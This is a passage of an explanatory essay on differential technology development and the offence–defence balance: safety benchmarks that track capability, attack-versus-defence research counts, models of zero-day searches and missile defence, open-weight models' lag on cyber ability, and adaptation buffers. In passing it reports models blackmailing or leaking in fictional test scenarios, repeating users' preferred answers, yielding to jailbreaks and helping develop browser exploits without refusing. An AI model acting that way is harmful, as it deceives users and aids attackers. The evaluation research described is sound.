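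The drug bans also drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Researchers work openly and need funding, so a ban affects them more than it affects criminals. A ban could therefore undermine differential development by stopping the researchers who are working on protection. A ban on studying a dangerous pathogen, for example, could delay a vaccine while doing little to stop someone who plans to use the pathogen as a weapon.

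### One funder can start a project, but restraint needs everyone

Restraint becomes harder as the number of people able to act grows. Suppose that releasing a certain organism would be a mistake and that ten laboratories could do it. Each has good intentions and decides independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

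1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With 50 laboratories, the probability is 92%. Sandberg, Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can occur even when nobody is malicious or reckless. The laboratories can reduce the risk by sharing what they know and deciding together, but one laboratory that refuses can defeat the agreement.

The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If ten funders each have only a 30% chance of recognising a good idea, the chance that at least one of them does is about 97%. Sandberg therefore values having a variety of funders, since only one has to recognise the idea for the project to begin.

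The calculation is too optimistic if the funders read the same reports and consult the same experts, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A single funder also cannot always provide protection alone. For example, one organisation can pay for a new quantum-resistant encryption method, but millions of users must install it. And a project that looks protective may be harmful, in which case one funder's decision to start it is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

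### AI safety research as the hard case

In AI, it is often hard to tell a safer system from one that is merely more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably causes fewer accidents, but it is also a better product and more useful to a criminal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for aligning AI with its operators' intentions may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they let whoever controls the system direct it more precisely. It recommends that technical alignment work include a short assessment of this risk.

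Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much tests of AI safety overlapped with tests of general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

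| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Conversation quality, as a proxy for human preferences | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

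Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on those by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. A charity that paid for higher scores could end up funding the technology it wanted to protect people from. Benchmarks on which more capable models scored worse are more useful to such a charity, because they show which problems grew with capability.

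Small choices of method can determine whether a test tracks capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure of it, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of being wrong. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

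These correlations compare different models, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular technique makes a given model safer. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The models they compared are well behind those of 2026.

Later work has separated safety from capability more successfully. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure, separately from whether their beliefs are accurate. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, while simple interventions did improve honesty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general improvements in capability. Safety research can therefore produce improvements that scaling alone does not.

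It is unclear whether the available safety tests all measure the same thing. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 37 behaviours and found that models' scores on them tend to correlate, as people's scores on different mental abilities do. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On one benchmark, the small Llama-3.1-8B came first for not completing harmful tasks, but on another it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. The first benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence.

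Wang and colleagues also showed that a useless strategy could do well. One benchmark consists of records of AI agents at work, 52.7% of them unsafe, and the model under test must identify the unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is

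F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

That beat five of the 21 models, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would support only projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. This would give funders a rule for differential development that they could check for each grant. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation may be too unstable to use this way. In their original group of 21 models, more capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger group of 40, the correlation was −0.16, though the difference might be due to chance. A project could therefore pass or fail depending on which models the fund tested. The rule would also admit worthless projects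 if they were unrelated to capability.

Poor measurement may also slow safety research. AI systems increasingly do research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that they may speed up safety work less than capability work because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that help it solve more problems. It can't do the same for safety without a trustworthy score, so Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about clear criteria applies here too.

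### Attack papers and defence papers

In AI security, researchers can tell attack from defence fairly easily. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Fifteen of a further 21 surveys allowed a comparison, and their average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 among papers from security venues and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues. AI venues varied widely, and at three computer-vision conferences the ratio was between 4.6 to 1 and 17 to 1.

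The overall figure depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Adding up the reviews' separate counts, without removing duplicates, gives 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defence papers, and leaving it out reduces the ratio to 1.10. Also leaving out the review that cites the most defence papers, 162 against 19 attack papers, raises the ratio to 1.51. Zhang's count is good evidence that attack papers are common in the literature that reviewers cite, but weak evidence of how large the imbalance is across the whole field.

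Zhang blames the incentives. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less useful. Defences may also need changes to hardware or production systems that universities can't make. Companies do some of this work but have little reason to publish it, so published research probably understates how much defensive work exists.

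A literature with more papers on attacks than on defences can be reasonable, because researchers have to find a weakness before anyone can defend against it. Zhang accepts this argument for new areas but finds it less convincing for long-studied ones, such as stealing a model by querying it. He also takes seriously the objection that the shortage is in deploying existing defences. If so, paying engineers to install and maintain them would do more than paying for more defence papers.

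## Does more capability on both sides favour attack or defence?

A tool that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. Many AI capabilities are dual-use in this way, so a funder often can't help defenders without helping attackers too. Whether protection keeps pace then depends on which side gains more when both improve.

Researchers study this question using the offence–defence balance, a concept from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending,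 so that a state would need exactly $6 million to defeat one that spends $2 million.

More spending on both sides can favour defence, as it can with walls. An invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the spending to cover the whole border much more than doubles the protection. Partly because of the cost, France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

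They therefore define the balance through a function that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is some measure of success, such as territory captured. Investment can be in money or in capability. There are two ways to get a balance from this function:

- Fix the ratio of the two investments and calculate how well the attacker does. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, this is F(D/R, D).
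- Fix a level of success and find the smallest A that achieves it. The balance is D divided by that A, so a higher number means an easier attack.

The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, this added investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

### Ten flaws and two searchers

Their main example is the search for zero days, software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four of them in Windows. An attacker acquires a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender hasn't found.

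Suppose a system has N flaws and nobody adds new ones. Each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds and repairs min(N, D), which leaves a share (N − min(N, D))/N of all the flaws unrepaired. Because the searches are independent, the same share of the attacker's finds should still be usable:

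E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Unpatched flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use almost every flaw it finds. As effort grows, the defender covers more of the system and has already patched a larger share of the flaws the attacker finds. The attacker does best when each side has found half the flaws.

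An attacker who puts in four times the defender's effort can expect as many as 7.5 usable flaws, but gets none once the defender has found all ten. The other measure shows the same pattern. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs 1.1 units of effort against a defender who puts in 1 unit, 2 units against a defender who puts in 5, and 5 units against a defender who puts in 8. If the defender puts in more than 9 units, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

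Garfinkel and Dafoe write that technology can change the balance between attack and defence by creating a new kind of conflict, changing the function F, or increasing the investments A and D. They treat automated tools for finding flaws mainly as an increase in both investments, since each hour of searching finds more. Other things being equal, such tools would help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

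Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. Suppose a border has ten points where an invader could attack. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the invader needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the invader concentrates its own. If both sides have two units, 1.2 units get through. If both have four, 0.8 get through, and if both have five, none do. The defender can stop the invasion with half a unit at each point, half the maximum that can usefully fight there, because defending a point takes fewer troops than attacking it.

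### When the pattern holds

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient but not necessary for this pattern. The conditions apply to an attack surface, the set of points where an attacker might strike.

- **Local defence superiority:** a defender who fully covers a point stops almost everything there.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
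- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to get through somewhere.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, which divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

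E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 80% and Q is 50%, ten missiles against 20 interceptors score an average of 0.2 hits, and a hundred missiles against 200 interceptors score 2. The average number of hits grows in proportion to the size of the battle, without limit. To keep it at 0.2 against a hundred missiles, the ship would need about 340 interceptors, which is 17 times as many interceptors for ten times as many missiles. In theory, packing interceptors densely enough would stop every missile, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

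Filling the airspace may be more plausible with drone swarms, because defensive drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that defence would eventually win a contest between swarms. This analysis matters less if defenders mostly use guns instead of drones.

They leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work. Saturation looks difficult in both cases. Staff who recognised one deceptive email, for example, may still believe the next, whereas a company can repair a program permanently.

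### New flaws, slow repairs and shared tools

In the simple software model, defence wins completely at high effort. That result depends on three assumptions.

Software companies keep changing their products, so new flaws keep appearing, and AI may increase their number. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) concludes that AI will probably yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend" (quoted in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025), although AI may also help people design less vulnerable ones.

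Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. In the meantime, an attacker can find the same flaw and exploit it.

This invented example relaxes both assumptions. Developers add 20 flaws a month, and users replace their software after two years on average, which removes its flaws. Attackers and defenders are equally good at searching for flaws. The table gives the average number of flaws that attackers know about and can use at any time.

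| Average time each side needs to find a flaw | Usable flaws if repair is instant | Usable flaws if repair takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 57 | 58 |
| 2 years | 80 | 83 |
| 2 months | 18 | 28 |
| 1 week | 2.5 | 19 |

In the second row, where repair is instant, attackers find a third of the flaws first, defenders find another third first, and users replace the software before anyone finds the rest. The flaws that attackers find first remain usable for another 12 months on average, so attackers have 20 × 1/3 × 12 = 80 usable flaws at any time.

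When new flaws keep appearing, the number that attackers can use still rises and then falls, but it no longer reaches zero. Repair takes a month, and when both sides search very quickly, attackers can use nearly every flaw for that whole month, so there are always close to 20 usable flaws. Better searching can't reduce that number much further, but halving the repair time would roughly halve it.

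Repairs may also slow down as discovered flaws accumulate. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose repair teams have limited capacity and get worse at judging which flaws matter when they are overloaded. If a team can fix 100 flaws a month and a new tool reports 150 a month, the backlog grows by 600 in a year. The paper concludes that finding flaws faster is not a sufficient defence on its own.

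*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts new attackers at a rate that depends on how many are already exploiting it. A simplified version begins with one attacker, and each attacker exploits the flaw once a day. If attackers multiply at a rate g and defenders close such flaws at a faster rate m, the expected total number of exploits is 1/(m − g). At a closing rate of 12% a day, the expected total is about 17 if the number of attackers grows by 6% a day, 50 if it grows by 10%, and unlimited if it grows by 12% or more. In the full model, the expected total stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so strengthening only one of them may not help. The number of real attackers is limited, and the paper also considers a version in which they eventually lose interest.

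Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently may overstate the attackers' advantage. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker with the same effort as the defender would never find a flaw the defender had missed. An attacker with 8 units of effort against the defender's 5 would have three usable flaws, compared with four if the searches were independent.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best later analysis supports his claim about rediscovery, though not conclusively. They add that attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would favour defenders. Defenders would gain this advantage only if both sides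 had similar tools and defenders used theirs at least as much as attackers did. Organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, would benefit less.

### Has technology shifted the balance before?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks large shifts in the balance between attack and defence are rare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he notes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

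Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must secure their own computers. His follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing the ship. Owners of more valuable targets can afford more countermeasures.

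Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence. A strong defence can prolong a war and increase deaths, as in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1%.

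A temporary advantage can also do permanent damage. Many states have conquered or destroyed others, and a later return to balance doesn't help those already conquered. O'Keefe adds that an AI system might use weapons it doesn't need to defend itself against, such as a poison that affects only living things. In that case, Tabarrok's argument that attackers must also defend wouldn't apply.

O'Keefe's last argument is that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600 no conflict in Tabarrok's data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several did in each later century. A commenter on O'Keefe's post offers the alternative explanation that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the British population but hardly affected the global figure. The rise in the worst death tolls is therefore weak evidence that weapons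 have outpaced defences.

The balance between attack and defence has clearly shifted at times in military history, often only temporarily. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) describes how siege cannons made medieval fortifications highly vulnerable in the early 15th century, until Italian architects developed a new kind of fortress that could resist them. It also compares the Soviet Union with France in the Second World War. The Soviet army lost about four million soldiers in the second half of 1941 but had enough territory to retreat, learn and improve its defences, whereas France fell before it could adapt.

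Tabarrok's evidence makes a lasting collapse of defence less likely, but it is little help in judging whether defenders would survive a sudden attack long enough to respond, or how much harm small groups could do. The balance between states could stay the same while explosives and rapid-fire weapons enable one person to kill many more people. The lack of a major biological attack so far is also weak evidence, as it is for any rare disaster.

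### The same weapon in different conflicts

Many scholars of international relations argue that a technology has no fixed balance between attack and defence, because the balance depends on who is fighting, where, and for what. Napoleon's armies moved quickly through the rich farmland of central Europe because they could live off it. In poorer Russia they needed long supply columns, which slowed them down. In 1940 both France and Germany had tanks, but Germany grouped nearly all of its tanks in independent divisions that could use their speed, while France spread more of its own among the infantry.

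Even within one field, people mean different things by the balance between attack and defence. Lohn finds that it can refer to the likelihood of conflict, the extent of the damage, the power to coerce or the difficulty of an operation. An AI tool could make small intrusions easier and large disruptions harder. He thinks defining a single balance probably isn't feasible or even desirable, and that the goal should be to push towards defence wherever the balance stands now.

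A stronger defence can also make war more likely. Suppose two states each have enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither attacks. If one builds an effective missile shield, it could strike first and intercept the other's remaining missiles. The other state may build more missiles, or attack before the shield is ready. Similarly, a vaccine that protects a state's own population could make that state less afraid to use the disease as a weapon.

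States also compare the cost of attacking with the cost of waiting. A country that must spend twice as much as its neighbour to win by attacking, but five times as much to defend itself successfully if the neighbour attacks, has a reason to strike first, even though it is at a disadvantage either way. A new defensive weapon that raised the cost of winning by attacking to three times the neighbour's spending wouldn't remove that reason, because attacking would still cost less than defending.

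Even the link between offensive advantage and war is disputed. The usual theory is that wars become more likely when attacking is easy, because states have more to gain from conquest and more to fear from each other. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, in circulation as a draft since the 1990s, argues that changes in military technology and organisation suggest the reverse. One of his reasons, as Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise it, is that if offensive advantages make the results of war less predictable, cautious leaders may avoid starting one.

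These criticisms matter most for conflicts between states, where each side can be both attacker and defender, and less for crime and terrorism. A hospital that patches its computers doesn't threaten anyone, and its defences give criminals no new reason to attack. Differential development is therefore easier to justify for protective technologies that are useless for aggression.

### The worst balance may be in the middle

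Bressler and colleagues argue that a step towards defence can leave rival states worse off. In their model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, second best when offence does, and worst when neither has an advantage. The 2021 version of the paper was a preprint without peer review.

The model has two identical states, which choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, and the winner takes its territory and no longer needs an army. In the simplest version, with arms spending fixed, a state has no reason to attack as long as

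(1 − a + g/2)/(1 − d) ≥ (1 − a) + p × w/(1 − d)

The left side is the value of permanent peace and the right side is the value of attacking. Each state has resources of 1 a year and spends *a* of that on arms. The issues in dispute are worth *g*, which the states split equally in peacetime. The chance of winning is *p*, and victory is worth *w* a year from then on. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit received next year.

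The burden of staying armed can itself be a reason for war, because it makes peace less attractive. With g = 0.5, d = 0.9 and w = 1.65, if arms take up 10% of resources, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of victory exceeds 64%. If they take up 30%, that threshold falls to 53%.

In the full model, states choose their arms spending and war is a series of operations. As offence gets stronger, states first have to spend more to deter each other. Near the middle of this range, an extra unit of arms has its greatest effect on who wins, so wars use the largest share of each state's resources and last a long time. With a strong offensive advantage, striking first matters more than the size of the army, so states spend less on arms and wars end sooner. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where more than a century of civil war was followed by two and a half centuries of peace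 after three warlords built permanent armies and learned to take castles with cannons.

We shouldn't conclude that helping attackers is good. The second-best outcome in the model is a quick conquest, but governments have often expected one and got years of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The model also leaves out other countries and the danger of a bad regime that nobody can remove. It assumes that one side's victory ends the conflict permanently, which isn't true of crime or terrorism.

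The result also no longer holds if war would harm the attacker so much that even certain victory isn't worth it. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think nuclear weapons may create it for much of the world. States then have no reason to attack, however much new cyber or AI weapons favour offence. They note that effective missile defence would work against this condition by reducing the harm to the winner.

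### Passing through the middle quickly

In the software model, equal improvements help the attacker up to the level of effort at which both sides have found half of the flaws, and help the defender beyond it. Experts disagree about which side AI will favour. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects it to favour defence, because AI is good at detection but struggles with deception. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, warns that new advances may disproportionately help attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does.

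The model can't settle the dispute because nobody knows how many flaws a system has. A defender who has found five is at the turning point if there are ten, but far from it if there are a thousand. Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of the total, because the number of flaws that both find should be about A × D/N. If two teams each find 50 flaws, and 25 are the same, the estimate is 100. But if their tools tend to find the same flaws, the teams will underestimate the total and think they are safer than they are.

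The model also leaves out time, which matters when capability rises quickly. Suppose search effort doubles at a steady rate on both sides, with one side always four months ahead. The table shows the original ten-flaw system as the defender's effort grows from 1 to 10. Exposure is the number of usable flaws summed over time, so two flaws usable for three months count as six flaw-months.

| Effort doubles every | Side that is four months ahead | Most usable flaws at any time | Total exposure |
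|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Attacker | 2.8 | 157 flaw-months |
| 2 years | Defender | 2.2 | 125 flaw-months |
| 4 months | Attacker | 5.0 | 43 flaw-months |
| 4 months | Defender | 1.25 | 12 flaw-months |

Fast growth reduces total exposure in both cases by shortening the dangerous period from 80 months to 13. But this depends on the model's optimistic assumptions that nobody adds flaws and that repair is instant. If repair takes as long as before, faster searching still leaves flaws exposed until they are patched. Total exposure may also be the wrong measure, because an automated attacker that can strike thousands of organisations in a day may do most of its damage when it has the most usable flaws. Fast growth makes that peak higher if the attacker is ahead.

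A lead of four months also matters much more when growth is fast. The attacker's peak is about a quarter higher when the attacker has the lead than when the defender does if the doubling time is two years, and four times as high if it is four months. Attackers may get that lead because they can use unreliable tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt without standard ways to assure their quality, while attackers don't need such assurance. It adds that the balance depends partly on who is given access to models, which could give defenders the lead instead.

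## How much time do defenders get before a dangerous AI capability spreads?

A company that trains a new AI model usually offers it only through its own service, so for a while the company controls who can use the most capable system. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders should use this time, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare for what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

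Toner expects every buffer to end, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Training the best model costs more and more, so a government can track who is closest to superintelligence by watching the largest computing clusters. But to stop novices from hacking the power grid, it has to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, and more people can afford that level each year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

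### How far behind are open models?

After a dangerous capability first appears, defenders at present usually have until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model.

Researchers estimate the lag by taking an open model's test score and working out how much earlier the best closed models reached it. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* (2026) includes a similar estimate for cyber ability alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses the institute's own tests, which include specific hacking tasks and simulated networks.

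| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, before the 2026 update | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, for GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

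The lag is clearly shorter than in 2024, but a change from three months to four is too small to show that open developers are now falling behind. Open models seem to trail further in cyber than in general ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare now that the cyber gap has narrowed.

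These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which would explain some of the difference. If the same correction applied to Epoch's average, it would rise from four months to nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

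An average can also hide a large gap in the skill that matters. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The leading US models averaged 76.2%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was far behind them but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped develop attacks without refusing.

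AISI counts from the release of the closed model. The company may have had the model for months before that, so the capability can exist for longer than AISI measures. Most defenders can't use those extra months because they don't yet know about the capability.

### Price, theft and later improvements

Estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper vary, partly because some measure model size and others measure prices or costs. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected test results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one fixed score fell about tenfold in a year, though some of that fall may reflect small models tuned to the tests. It also compares prices. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens (fragments of words) written by GPT-4. For GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025 and is at least comparable on many tests, it charged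 about a fifteenth as much, so the price fell nearly fourfold a year. Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years, which implies a fall of about threefold a year.

Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a dangerous capability, and a criminal group can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can afford it, which takes three years if costs fall tenfold a year, a little over five at Puri's price trend, and six at Mosaic's rate. Defenders have months rather than the years that falling costs alone would give them, because other well-funded developers reach the same level and publish their models.

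Shrinking model size still matters after a model is published, because a new open model may need expensive server chips, which limits who can run it privately. Toner notes that it often takes only a couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once required a world-class cluster.

Theft could end the buffer at any time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) think AI companies can learn to protect their models from terrorists and from employees who want to leak them. They consider protection against the most capable states implausible, since it could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers US companies depend on. However, a state that steals a model may keep it secret, and Hendrycks and his coauthors worry more about somebody publishing the weights.

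People also find ways to get more out of models that already exist. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three of them:

- **More computing per question:** with a new method of combining many attempts, a small open model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Better surrounding software:** tools and instructions can turn a model into an effective hacking agent, and once someone publishes the recipe, anyone can copy it.
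- **Restricted assets:** a government could add secret data on software flaws or pathogens. In one study of specialised data, the improvement was equivalent to about 1,000 times more training compute.

Improvements of this kind can eliminate the buffer. If someone discovers that a model already on thousands of private computers can attack power stations, defenders get no warning because there is no new release. The underlying model still limits what such methods can achieve, and Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The methods matter most when an open model is already close to a dangerous level.

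### What can defenders do in four months?

Whether four months is enough depends on how long a defence takes to put in place. If it takes T months and the buffer lasts B months, work must begin no later than B − T months after the capability appears. If B − T is negative, work must begin before the capability appears. The table applies this to three measures, with buffers of four and 16 months. Software updates for power and water systems can take years or even decades, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so the second row uses three years as an example. The last row uses 15 years, the midpoint of the 10 to 20 years that earlier changes of encryption took.

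| Measure | Time needed | Latest start with a 4-month buffer | Latest start with a 16-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw in a frequently updated browser | 1 month | 3 months after the capability appears | 15 months after |
| Update the control software of a power network | 3 years | 2 years 8 months before | 1 year 8 months before |
| Replace an encryption standard | 15 years | 14 years 8 months before | 13 years 8 months before |

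Only the browser repair fits inside a four-month buffer. Power companies often can't install updates promptly because their systems must run without interruption, or because the company that wrote the software has closed. They also can't count on repairing the damage quickly, since replacing a large transformer can take years. They therefore have to order spare transformers before anyone knows a model can carry out the attack.

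Toner recommends gaining time by delaying the wide availability of dangerous capabilities and by forecasting them more clearly so that work can start sooner. One forecasting method is an uplift trial, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. For measures that take several years, an early forecast can help far more than a few extra months of delay.

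### Should governments strengthen defences or restrict the technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should focus on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and helping software developers adopt AI, would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

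They reject nonproliferation because they think it can't last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals can ignore licences, and inspectors would have to monitor more and more computers as training gets cheaper. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had neglected its other defences would be vulnerable as soon as somebody leaked a model's weights.

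Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests, because it often lacks the context to recognise them. For example, a marketer and a fraudster could make the same request for a persuasive email. Email filters and browser protections work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

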